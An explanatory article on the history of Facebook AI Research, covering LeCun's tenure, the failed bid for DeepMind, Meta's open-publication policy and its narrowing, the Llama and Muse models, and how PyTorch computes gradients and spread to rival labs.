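# Facebook AI Research and Meta's Llama models: a frontier AI lab led by sceptics of AI doom

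## What was Facebook AI Research, and why does it matter to the debate over who started the AI race?

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) was the artificial intelligence lab of Facebook, the social media company that renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, became its first director in December 2013. The lab published its research openly, created the software library PyTorch, and in early 2023 produced the first of Meta's Llama language models. FAIR is now one of four groups inside a much larger division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

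The history of Facebook AI Research is of interest partly because of a claim about its rivals. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They gave its dangers as one reason for starting the company or for governing it in an unusual way. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone ran an office in Berkeley for people working on such dangers, came to think that this worry had pushed the technology forward. In Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he wrote that three overlapping communities had played "a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs". The communities were AI alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and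 the rationality community around the website LessWrong. He also thought they had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that AGI would arrive sooner than it would have without them.

Habryka had little reason to boast about this, since he gave the claim as one of his grounds for closing the office. He had spent almost a decade building up these communities and had begun to doubt that helping them grow was good for the world. In a note from October 2022 he went further and credited people worried about AGI with "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". He suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at advancing it than the average AI researcher, though he allowed that the communities might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas. The post does not estimate the size of the speed-up, and insiders can overrate their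 own movement's influence. But the economist Tyler Cowen, who is much keener on fast AI progress, also quoted the passage in April 2023, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, and called the movements' influence "truly remarkable".

Facebook's lab is a natural test of this claim because it had most of what the other labs had except the fear of AGI. According to Quartz, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, approached LeCun with "a blank check to build the world's best AI research lab". By January 2018 LeCun was managing more than a hundred researchers. He later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But he dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, and Zuckerberg had written in 2016 that "we should not be afraid of AI". If frontier AI needed founders who feared AGI to get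 started, Facebook should have stayed behind or caught up only by following others. If money, talent and computing power were enough, Facebook should have reached the frontier on its own, and the worried founders' contribution would look smaller.

This is one case and not a clean experiment. DeepMind already existed when Facebook opened its lab, which may have been a reaction to it, and Facebook's researchers could read what other labs published. LeCun's opinions are also a confounder, because he was sceptical of language models as well as of AI doom. After leaving Meta, he told MIT Technology Review that it was simply false that making language models bigger would lead to human-level intelligence. He does expect machines to reach that level, but by another route and not within a year or two. So if Facebook was slow to build large language models, the cause could have been a scientific bet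 unrelated to how much anyone feared AI.

### The vocabulary

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. ChatGPT and its competitors are language models with a good deal of extra training.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn its input into a prediction, and they contain what it has learned. People use their number as a rough measure of a model's size. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 and marketed as small enough for a personal computer, has 30 billion. Muse Spark Open, released in October, has 816 billion, of which it uses 42 billion at a time.

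Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Developers then do post-training, which trains the model on narrower tasks such as following instructions or fixing software.

Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests why pretraining matters even when post-training gets most of the attention. Meta ran two of its models, Muse Spark 1.3 and the larger Muse Wonder Full, at several levels of reasoning effort and compared their scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training with their scores on tasks it had not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes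 this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger pretrained model, which it says helped the later training carry over to more tasks. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Meta picked both sets of tasks and the two models may differ in other ways.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. Few organisations can train a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time, mainly because of the compute required. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre it describes as gigawatt-scale. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

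Parameters are also called weights, and a model whose developer publishes them has open weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and modify it, and the developer has no practical way to take the copies back. Meta and much of the press call Llama "open source", which is a looser description, since a developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data private and restricting use through the licence. The Associated Press (2025) more carefully described Llama as a model whose "core components are publicly released for others to use or modify". The first version was less open, as Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

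### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Facebook founds FAIR, with LeCun as director |
| 2017 | FAIR releases PyTorch, a free library for building and training neural networks |
| October 2021 | Facebook becomes Meta; FAIR keeps its initials, which now stand for Fundamental AI Research |
| February 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA, the first Llama model |
| June 2025 | Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs and moves FAIR into it |
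| End of 2025 | LeCun leaves Meta to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence |
| April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark, the first model from the new division |
| October 2026 | Meta releases Muse Wonder, which it presents as a frontier model |

### Who ran what

Most of Meta's models did not come out of LeCun's lab, though people often talk as if they all did, because he was at the company for twelve years and was its public face in AI for most of that time. He directed FAIR for only about the first four years, and after that a series of other people held the management posts.

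| Person | Post | Dates | Llama and Muse models from that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Director of FAIR | December 2013 to January 2018 | None |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist | January 2018 to end of 2025 | None |
| Jérôme Pesenti | Head of AI, over both FAIR and the applied group | January 2018 to 2022 | None |
| Joelle Pineau | Head of FAIR | 2023 to May 2025 | LLaMA |
| Ahmad Al-Dahle | Head of the generative AI product group | From February 2023 | Llama 2, 3 and 4 |
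| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, head of Meta Superintelligence Labs | From June 2025 | Muse |

The 2018 change is the one that matters most for reading LeCun's role. Facebook hired Pesenti, who had helped to develop the Watson system at IBM and had then run the AI start-up BenevolentTech. As SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook as new AI boss joins* (2018) reported, he took charge of FAIR and also of Applied Machine Learning, the group that built AI into Facebook's products. (Some biographies, among them Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*, end LeCun's directorship in 2017, but the handover came in late January 2018.)

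LeCun kept control of FAIR's research direction in his new role, but he now reported to Pesenti, who ran the lab from day to day. LeCun seems to have wanted this. He told Quartz at the time that he was "quite happy to hand that over", referring to managing researchers and promoting AI inside the company. Years later he told MIT Technology Review that he had rather hated being a director and was no good at managing careers. He saw his job from 2018 on as doing research and getting other people interested in the right problems.

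In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA on a Friday, and the following Monday Zuckerberg announced a new "top-level product group" for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Later Llama models came from this group rather than FAIR. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that Al-Dahle, who had joined Meta in 2020 after sixteen years at Apple, would lead the group and report to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. FAIR continued under Pineau, a computer science professor at McGill University in Montreal, whose last day, Reuters reported, was 30 May 2025. Al-Dahle stayed at Meta until January 2026, when he joined the home-rental company Airbnb, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026).

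LeCun said in a November 2025 post on X that he had not worked on any Llama model, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He said that about a dozen people at FAIR's Paris lab made the first one, that the generative AI product group made Llama 2, 3 and 4, and that his own contribution was to argue for releasing Llama 2 openly. He had a motive to say this, as he was leaving Meta and Llama 4 had disappointed Zuckerberg. But his account agrees with what Axios reported about the product group when it was new, and Sifted, which covers European start-ups, also traces Llama to the Paris lab.

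LeCun still mattered to Llama. Sifted reports that he pushed the company to open the Paris lab in 2015, eight years before the lab produced LLaMA. Akash Sriram of Reuters noted that both Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had credited LeCun with laying the foundations of the company's AI work, including Llama. Executives tend to be generous about a famous colleague who is leaving, but LeCun did found the lab that made the first model. He influenced Llama through hiring, the choice of research problems and the argument for openness, but he did not decide how many chips a model would get or when it would ship.

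The 2025 reorganisation moved LeCun further from those decisions. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and brought in its chief executive, Wang, to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune (2025), which described the change in November when news broke that LeCun would be leaving. Wang also took direct charge of TBD Lab, which builds the division's large language models, while FAIR remained a separate research group.

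That leaves Zuckerberg as the only person in charge throughout. He recruited LeCun, set up Al-Dahle's product group, hired Wang and controlled the spending. If Meta counts as a frontier developer run by people who did not believe in AI doom, it is mostly because of him, at least after 2018. The description fits the Llama years better than the Muse years, since in November 2026 Wang warned publicly that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could leave humanity disempowered or extinct.

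## Was the lab a reaction to DeepMind?

In 2024, Zuckerberg gave South Park Commons, a tech community in San Francisco, his account of why Facebook built the lab. He said he had wanted to buy DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis used Facebook's interest to get a good price from Google and sold to Google instead. "So we kind of did it ourselves," Zuckerberg said in a clip that Fortune published as *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024).

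If he is right, Facebook's lab is weaker evidence about whether AI needed founders who feared it, because the lab would be a response to a company that had such founders. But the dates only partly support him. Facebook had an AI team before DeepMind turned it down, and it announced LeCun's appointment seven weeks before news broke that Google had bought DeepMind.

### From ImageNet to Facebook's first AI team

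In the autumn of 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won the ImageNet contest, in which programs get five guesses to name the main object in a photograph from a list of a thousand categories. Their program missed 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed 26.2%.

The winners used a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, to detect larger shapes. LeCun had developed this design at Bell Labs, AT&T's research centre, more than twenty years earlier. Much of what had changed since then was the amount of labelled data and computing power available, and large internet companies had plenty of both. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun recalls that companies deployed these networks widely within months.

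Hinton and his students then formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products, and auctioned it in December 2012. Google won with a bid of $44 million, against Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind. Facebook did not bid, so at the end of 2012 it was not yet competing for the best-known researchers in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Facebook was already buying technology of this kind, though. In June 2012, before the ImageNet result, it bought Face.com, an Israeli company whose software recognised faces in photographs. It also used simpler machine learning to choose what people saw. In 2013 Zuckerberg, his chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer and other executives reviewed the company's first decade and asked what it would need for the next ten or twenty years, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence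 lab*. By then some Facebook engineers were trying out convolutional networks. Zuckerberg liked their work and hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Ranzato, a former doctoral student of LeCun's, had worked there on a program that learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube stills.

On 20 September 2013 MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook had an eight-person group, known internally as the AI team, that had recently started work. The story, which Salon reprinted as *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts*, describes what Facebook wanted before any well-known names joined. An average user could have seen about 1,500 updates a day, and Facebook's software cut these to between 30 and 60. Schroepfer wanted the software to choose better, and he also mentioned helping people organise their photos. Srinivas Narayanan,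 an engineering manager helping to assemble the group, said it would also do general research and make that research public.

Zuckerberg told investors on 30 October that Facebook had formed the group in September to do "world-class artificial intelligence research" using what people had shared on Facebook, and had begun assembling some of the best people in the field (*Q3 FY2013 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2013). He also mentioned the purchase of Mobile Technologies, a speech recognition and translation company, which would extend the work from photos to voice. So by the end of October Facebook had publicly committed to the group and planned to recruit well-known scientists.

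### The talks with DeepMind

Facebook was trying to buy DeepMind by then or soon afterwards. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* dated the serious talks to "late last year", meaning late 2013, and reported that nobody outside knew why they had failed.

According to Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis had dinner with Zuckerberg and came away unconvinced that Zuckerberg understood what AI was. A LessWrong *Book review* of the history says that Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. DeepMind was short of money, and Hassabis disliked raising it. He was not enthusiastic about joining Google either, but he believed its promise of enough computing power.

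Zuckerberg's and Hassabis's accounts are compatible on the facts, since a high offer from Facebook would have helped DeepMind get a better price from Google even if Hassabis never meant to accept it. They differ on what the refusal meant, and each man's version flatters him more than the other's does. In Zuckerberg's version he lost to a clever negotiator, while in Hassabis's version DeepMind chose the buyer with the better grasp of AI. Facebook's later spending gives Hassabis's version some support. In March 2014 it agreed to buy Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, for about $2 billion, roughly three times what Google had paid for DeepMind.

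### How Facebook got LeCun

Soon after Facebook appointed him, LeCun described his recruitment in an interview for New York University's Center for Data Science, which he had founded. Facebook first asked him and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal, for advice on getting into the field. Schroepfer asked whether LeCun would like to join, but he refused because he was happy at NYU, did not want to leave New York, and had projects in robotics and computational neuroscience that he could not pursue in industry. Facebook then asked him to suggest other good people, and he did.

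Zuckerberg then called LeCun and said he wanted to create a research lab. LeCun repeated that he was not leaving NYU or New York. The two later met in California, and LeCun concluded that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced lab with "very, very ambitious goals". Facebook accepted his conditions. He would remain a part-time professor, keep his students and his teaching, give up only the directorship of the data science centre, and run the new lab from an office a short walk from the university.

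This account does not mention DeepMind, but that proves little, because LeCun may not have known about the confidential takeover talks and a university interview was not the place to discuss them. The order of events is better evidence. Facebook went to LeCun for advice and names, and Zuckerberg already had the idea of a lab by the time they spoke. The exchange must have taken some weeks, so Facebook was probably courting LeCun while it still hoped to buy DeepMind.

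Facebook announced LeCun's appointment on Monday 9 December 2013, during NIPS, the main academic conference on neural networks. He would start in January, and the lab would have sites in New York, London and Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, AFP reported in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*. Rob Fergus, another NYU professor, joined with him. LeCun told AFP that the lab would be the largest research facility of its kind in the world but would not give numbers, according to Rob Lever's *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data* (2013). It was much smaller than that for some time, and Popular Science counted about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in 2015.

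Facebook also tried to hire Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who, like Ranzato, had done his doctorate under LeCun. He stayed and now leads Google DeepMind, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Facebook may also have planned a London site to recruit DeepMind's staff, but this is a guess based on DeepMind's location. Popular Science's list of the lab's offices in 2015 includes Paris but not London.

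Google's purchase of DeepMind became public on 26 January 2014. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported a price of more than half a billion dollars, and later accounts put it at about $650 million. The deal included an ethics board meant to stop Google from misusing DeepMind's technology.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

The earliest events fit the view that Facebook created the lab to improve its products. Before the ImageNet result, Facebook had bought Face.com and was already using machine learning to rank posts, place adverts and suggest friends. After his appointment, LeCun listed ranking the news feed and choosing adverts among the lab's possible uses. James Hendler, a data scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Lever that people in the field had speculated for a while that Facebook would need AI researchers to fix its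 feed. Facebook also put the work to use in its products fairly soon. In June 2014 it published DeepFace, a system that matched faces with more than 97% accuracy, and it later used the system to tag people in photos.

But if Facebook had only wanted a better news feed, it would have had no reason to give a professor a lab on his own terms. Its eight-person team could have gone on improving the feed without LeCun. He told NYU that he had two goals, building intelligent machines and understanding human intelligence, and that machines as intelligent as people were far away. Facebook's product needs explain why it had the team and how Zuckerberg justified the team to investors, but they don't explain most of the lab's ambition.

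Competition with Google explains more of Facebook's decision to open the lab. Neil Lawrence, a British professor of machine learning, argued this four days after the announcement in *Facebook turns to machine learning* (2013). Google had bought Hinton's company and was already using the technology to let people search their own photos for bicycles or sunsets. In The Conversation's version, Lawrence calls the new lab "Mark Zuckerberg's response to Google's move". He noticed that Zuckerberg had come to the conference, hosted a reception for leading researchers the night before the announcement, and spent the rest of his time recruiting. Chief executives of companies that size did not usually do this at academic meetings.

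Others at the time saw it the same way. In September, MIT Technology Review had described Facebook as following Google and Microsoft. Two days after the announcement, *Facebook, Google in 'Deep Learning' Arms Race* (Efrati, 2013) described the tech giants as "battling to acquire expertise" in a field that had been obscure. The publisher's summary of Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of deep learning told through its researchers, also describes an arms race involving Google, Microsoft, Facebook and later OpenAI.

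A weakness of Lawrence's argument is that he infers a motive from the order of events. Facebook would also have moved after Google if both were responding to the same published result and Facebook was slower. But that doesn't explain why Facebook recruited as it did. The ImageNet method was public and any competent engineer could have copied it, but few people could improve on it. Once Google had hired some of them, Facebook had a reason to recruit others quickly and offer them unusual freedom. It hired Ranzato from Google, then approached Bengio and LeCun, Hinton's closest allies.

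The remaining explanation, Zuckerberg's, is the hardest to test because it depends so heavily on when DeepMind refused Facebook. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO* (2024), drawing on reporting in The Information, a technology news site, says the talks fell through in 2013. In that case, the refusal could have come before LeCun's final agreement with Facebook and helped to produce it. But The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's history, describes a bidding war in 2014 that included Zuckerberg. If Facebook was still bidding that January, it had founded its lab before it lost DeepMind, so the loss cannot have been the cause. The 2013 date seems more reliable because it comes from reporting at the time, and the reviewer may just have used the year of the sale.

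Even on that date, the refusal came too late to explain the AI team, Ranzato's hiring or Zuckerberg's promise to investors of world-class research. It could have affected the size of the lab and the choice of its director. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Hassabis would have been the obvious head of its AI research, with a staff in London already working towards AGI, and Facebook might not have needed a New York professor on special terms. Zuckerberg seems to have made a similar point in 2024, when he said that because Facebook did not end up with a closed lab, it got academics instead. Facebook had already decided to have a lab by the time it lost DeepMind, but the loss probably determined what sort of lab it would be.

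On this reading, Facebook wanted a research lab because it needed the technology and Google was ahead, so at about the same time it tried to buy DeepMind and hired LeCun to build a lab of its own.

### DeepMind's ties to people worried about AGI

The distinction matters because DeepMind owed a good deal to the communities that Habryka credited with speeding up AI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and in 2011 he told LessWrong readers that AI was the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered pathogens. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and argued early on that AGI could destroy humanity, introduced Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel had helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gave time and money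 to the study of existential risk, was another early investor and advised the company.

Even so, DeepMind was not a creation of people worried about AI. According to the LessWrong review, Thiel liked DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, and by late 2012 he would invest no more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", meaning the circle around Yudkowsky and Thiel who expected machines to overtake people. Hassabis did share one of the circle's assumptions, that AGI would be safest if a single project built it. He wanted above all to do science, and he might have found other money. But in 2010 few investors would fund a company that proposed to build AGI, and people from this circle did.

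Thiel connects the two companies more directly. He was Facebook's first outside investor and sat on its board from 2005 to 2022, including throughout the talks with DeepMind. He could easily have told Zuckerberg about DeepMind, but that isn't evidence that he did. Zuckerberg had other ways of hearing about it, since DeepMind was bidding for Hinton and hiring LeCun's students.

How independent Facebook's lab was of the people who worried about AGI depends on why Facebook founded it. The lab would owe something indirectly to Yudkowsky's introduction and Thiel's money if Facebook founded it because DeepMind had refused to sell, but almost nothing if the reason was the ImageNet result and Google's purchase of Hinton's company. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades for reasons of his own. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, later asked him why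 he continued although he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", in an exchange quoted in the LessWrong review. LeCun's convolutional networks, the labelled photographs and the fast chips also came from outside the circles that worried about AGI.

The dates suggest that this second line of influence better explains why Facebook took up AI research at all, though DeepMind may have influenced its decision to build a lab led by academics. The lab's founding is therefore fairly good, though imperfect, evidence that a large company would have entered the field even without the influence of founders who feared AGI. It is weaker evidence about how soon such a company would have pursued AGI itself, because Facebook had spent part of the autumn before hiring LeCun trying to buy DeepMind, which was already pursuing AGI.

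Facebook also influenced DeepMind. Its founders did not share the DeepMind founders' worries about AGI, but by Zuckerberg's own account, its interest helped Hassabis get a better price from Google. The review suggests that Elon Musk, who did fear AGI, may also have played a part. He had invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, after Facebook had announced its lab.

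## Why did the lab publish its work, and how did PyTorch come to be used by its rivals?

FAIR worked more like a university department than a company team. LeCun was still a professor at New York University when *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025) described his plan to leave Meta after twelve years. Pineau also remained a professor at McGill. The lab mainly produced papers, and its researchers often released the code behind them. "Pretty much everything we do is published," LeCun told Popular Science in 2015.

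The lab was small in 2015. *Facebook to expand artificial intelligence team to Paris* (Vanian, 2015) put its size at 40 in June. A few months later, Popular Science reported roughly 20 people each in New York and Menlo Park, and about five in the new Paris office, which worked with the French computer science institute Inria. Meta wrote in 2023 that "hundreds" had joined over the lab's first ten years.

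### Reasons for openness

LeCun said the lab published its work to help it recruit. He told Popular Science that a lab attracts the best people by having ambitious long-term goals, giving them some freedom and being very open about research. Academics build their reputations on published work, so a scientist who spends five years on secret projects may struggle to return to a university. The lab did attract well-known academics, including Léon Bottou, who came from Microsoft Research in 2015, and Vladimir Vapnik, the founder of statistical learning theory, who joined as a consultant. But both were old colleagues of LeCun's and might have joined whatever the publication policy.

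LeCun also expected outsiders to improve the lab's work. He said that no company, however big, could solve intelligence alone. At the time, his team was working with researchers at Twitter and DeepMind on a software library called Torch.

Openness also did little harm to Facebook's business, because the company earned its money from advertising and did not sell AI. A competitor could copy a paper on recognising photographs without gaining any of Facebook's users. LeCun pointed out that Facebook could put an idea that worked in front of 1.5 billion people within a month. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Soumith Chintala (2025), who led PyTorch for almost eight years, thanked Zuckerberg and Schroepfer for believing that open-sourcing was "a sound business strategy", and wrote that neither FAIR nor PyTorch would have happened without them.

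Zuckerberg has described the lab's openness as less deliberate. In the clip that Fortune published, he said that the academics Facebook got instead of DeepMind laid the foundation for an approach that was "overwhelmingly open source". He is probably right about the lab's culture, since academics expect to publish, but this is less convincing as an explanation of the policy. Narayanan had promised public research before Facebook hired LeCun, and probably before DeepMind turned Facebook down. LeCun also said that his ideas about openness matched the philosophy he found at Facebook. DeepMind published a great deal after Google bought it, so owning it would not necessarily have made Facebook secretive.

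### How Meta narrowed the policy in 2025

Meta's commitment to publishing weakened once it had AI products of its own to protect. By April 2025, former employees were telling Fortune (2025) that FAIR was "dying a slow death", and at least eight top researchers had left within a year. That autumn, The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* (2025) reported that FAIR's papers now needed an additional review before publication. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research, which could help competitors.

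Six people told The Information that some of the lab's members saw the change as a restriction on their freedom. Two said it bothered LeCun so much that in September he mused about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also partly reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

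A Meta spokesperson denied the harsher reading, saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", according to heise's *FAIR: Meta is grumbling in the AI team*. The denial is compatible with the report, because an extra review can slow or discourage papers without blocking any. Meta then announced on 22 October that it would cut about 600 AI jobs, and PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures* reports that FAIR was among the units affected. The timing fits the commercial explanation of the earlier openness better than the idea that Meta would publish on principle whatever the circumstances.

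### How PyTorch finds a gradient

PyTorch, a Python library, is the most widely used thing the lab gave away. It mainly calculates gradients.

Training starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient for a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. If the gradient is positive, lowering the parameter reduces the loss, and if it is negative, raising the parameter does. Training repeatedly calculates the gradient for every parameter and moves each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers once had to work out the gradient formulas for new network designs by hand, which was slow and easy to get wrong.

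PyTorch uses automatic differentiation instead. It records every operation as the model makes its prediction, then works backwards through the record, applying a simple rule to each operation.

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts a number y by multiplying an input x by w. Its loss is the squared error, (wx − y)². In this example, w is 3, x is 2 and the right answer y is 10. PyTorch works down the second column of this table and then up the last one.

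| Operation | Result, going forward | Effect of a small change in its input | Gradient of the loss, going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = w × x | 6 | a changes by 2 (the value of x) per unit of w | for w: −8 × 2 = −16 |
| b = a − y | −4 | b changes by 1 per unit of a | for a: −8 × 1 = −8 |
| loss = b² | 16 | the loss changes by 2b, or −8, per unit of b | for b: −8 |

The gradient for w is −16, so increasing w should reduce the loss. Raising w to 3.01 lowers the loss from 16 to about 15.84, a drop of about 16 times the change in w. If the training program moves w by a tenth of the gradient in the opposite direction, w becomes 4.6, the prediction becomes 9.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. A few more steps would bring w close to 5, where the loss is zero.

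Working backwards matters because a model has many parameters and only one loss. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter, even if there are a hundred billion. Working forwards would take a separate pass for each parameter, which would be far too slow for training a large model.

### Building the graph while the program runs

The record of operations is called a computation graph, and in the mid-2010s the popular frameworks made programmers build it in advance. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, originally worked this way. A programmer described the whole calculation, and TensorFlow turned the description into a fixed, or static, graph before running any numbers through it. *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020) compares this approach with PyTorch's, using the addition of two numbers as an example. In PyTorch, the variable for the sum holds the actual answer,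 while in a static framework it holds a reference to a calculation that has not happened yet.

Software can make static graphs run faster because it has the whole calculation in advance and can rearrange it. But mistakes in them are hard to find, since a program may fail long after the faulty line, and printing a variable to check it doesn't show a number.

PyTorch carries out each line immediately, building the graph as it goes and building a new one on each run. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, describe this as treating models as ordinary Python programs. A researcher can use normal loops and conditions, for example to make a network take more steps for a longer sentence, and can stop the program anywhere to inspect the numbers. One of their examples is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them. Each has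 its own loss, which depends on both networks. This is awkward to express in a rigid framework but takes a few lines in PyTorch.

People expected this style to be slow, because Python is slow. Paszke and colleagues got round the problem by having Python choose each operation and put it in a queue for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. When they traced the start of a training step for an image recognition network, the GPU took about three times as long to do the operations as the main processor took to queue them, so the GPU almost never had to wait.

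They also timed PyTorch against five other frameworks on six models. It was never more than 17% slower than the fastest, and the largest gap was on MobileNet, a compact image network, where the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle won. PyTorch was the fastest on three models, although on two of those it was compared only with TensorFlow. The developers ran these tests themselves on a single GPU, so the results are of little use for judging how PyTorch performs when training on thousands of chips. But they answer the objection that researchers would have to sacrifice much speed for convenience. Paszke and colleagues attributed the similar speeds to the frameworks using the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic.

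### From Torch to PyTorch

Little in this design was new, and much of it came from outside Facebook. In about 2010, Ronan Collobert, Clément Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote Torch7, the version of Torch that PyTorch grew out of. Kavukcuoglu is the DeepMind researcher Facebook failed to hire. Torch7 was fast, but researchers had to program it in Lua, a language few of them used for anything else.

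*PyTorch's design origins* (Chintala, 2023) says the groundwork for PyTorch began online in early 2016 among Torch7's contributors, after some of them had started separating Torch7's fast inner code from Lua. In Meta's account, which gives the company a larger role, a group of Facebook researchers set out in 2016, in collaboration with others, to fix the shortcomings of existing tools. Both accounts are probably fair. The 2019 PyTorch paper had 21 authors, eleven of whom worked at Facebook, while the first, Adam Paszke, was at the University of Warsaw, and others were at Twitter, Google, Nvidia and Oxford.

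PyTorch took the idea of building the graph during the run from Chainer, which the Japanese company Preferred Networks had released in 2015. According to a post on PyTorch's forum, *Re-integration with Chainer community*, PyTorch's developers modelled its user interface on Chainer's but wrote the code afresh and connected it to Torch7's internal code. Meta also lists Autograd, a small Python library from Harvard, among the influences.

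Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017 and at first gave it modest support. Chintala (2022) describes the early team as "bold, competent but very underfunded". The first version of the code for training on several machines at once was a class project by Paszke and three fellow undergraduates. In an early interview with O'Reilly, *Why AI and machine learning researchers are beginning to embrace PyTorch*, Chintala said that Facebook's product teams used a different framework, Caffe2, and converted PyTorch models into it to put them into service.

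The PyTorch team later merged with Caffe2's, which gave it many more engineers and steadier funding. In exchange, only Facebook's engineers could put changes into the code, and Chintala accepted some years of friction with outside contributors. Anyone could use PyTorch for free, but outsiders didn't have much control over it until later.

### Why rivals adopted it

Researchers switched to PyTorch quickly. At the end of 2018, fewer papers at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) used PyTorch than TensorFlow. A year later, 166 used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. In December 2019 PyTorch's blog reported a similar share, nearly 70% of the NeurIPS papers that cited a framework. The same post welcomed Preferred Networks, which had given up competing with its own framework, Chainer, to the PyTorch community.

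OpenAI, one of the labs whose founders worried about AGI, followed on 30 January 2020, when it chose PyTorch as its standard framework. It had previously used several, and it switched mainly to make its research more productive on large numbers of GPUs. According to OpenAI (2020), switching had cut the time it took to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. This is the clearest evidence that Facebook's software helped a rival, but it comes from OpenAI's own announcement and covers only one kind of research. The comparison is also with whatever those researchers had used before, so a better-designed TensorFlow might have saved them much of the same time.

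Rivals risked little by adopting PyTorch. They could run it on their own machines, read and change the code, and keep their results private. Facebook did not rent out computing power, so rivals with cloud businesses could use PyTorch without strengthening a competitor in that market.

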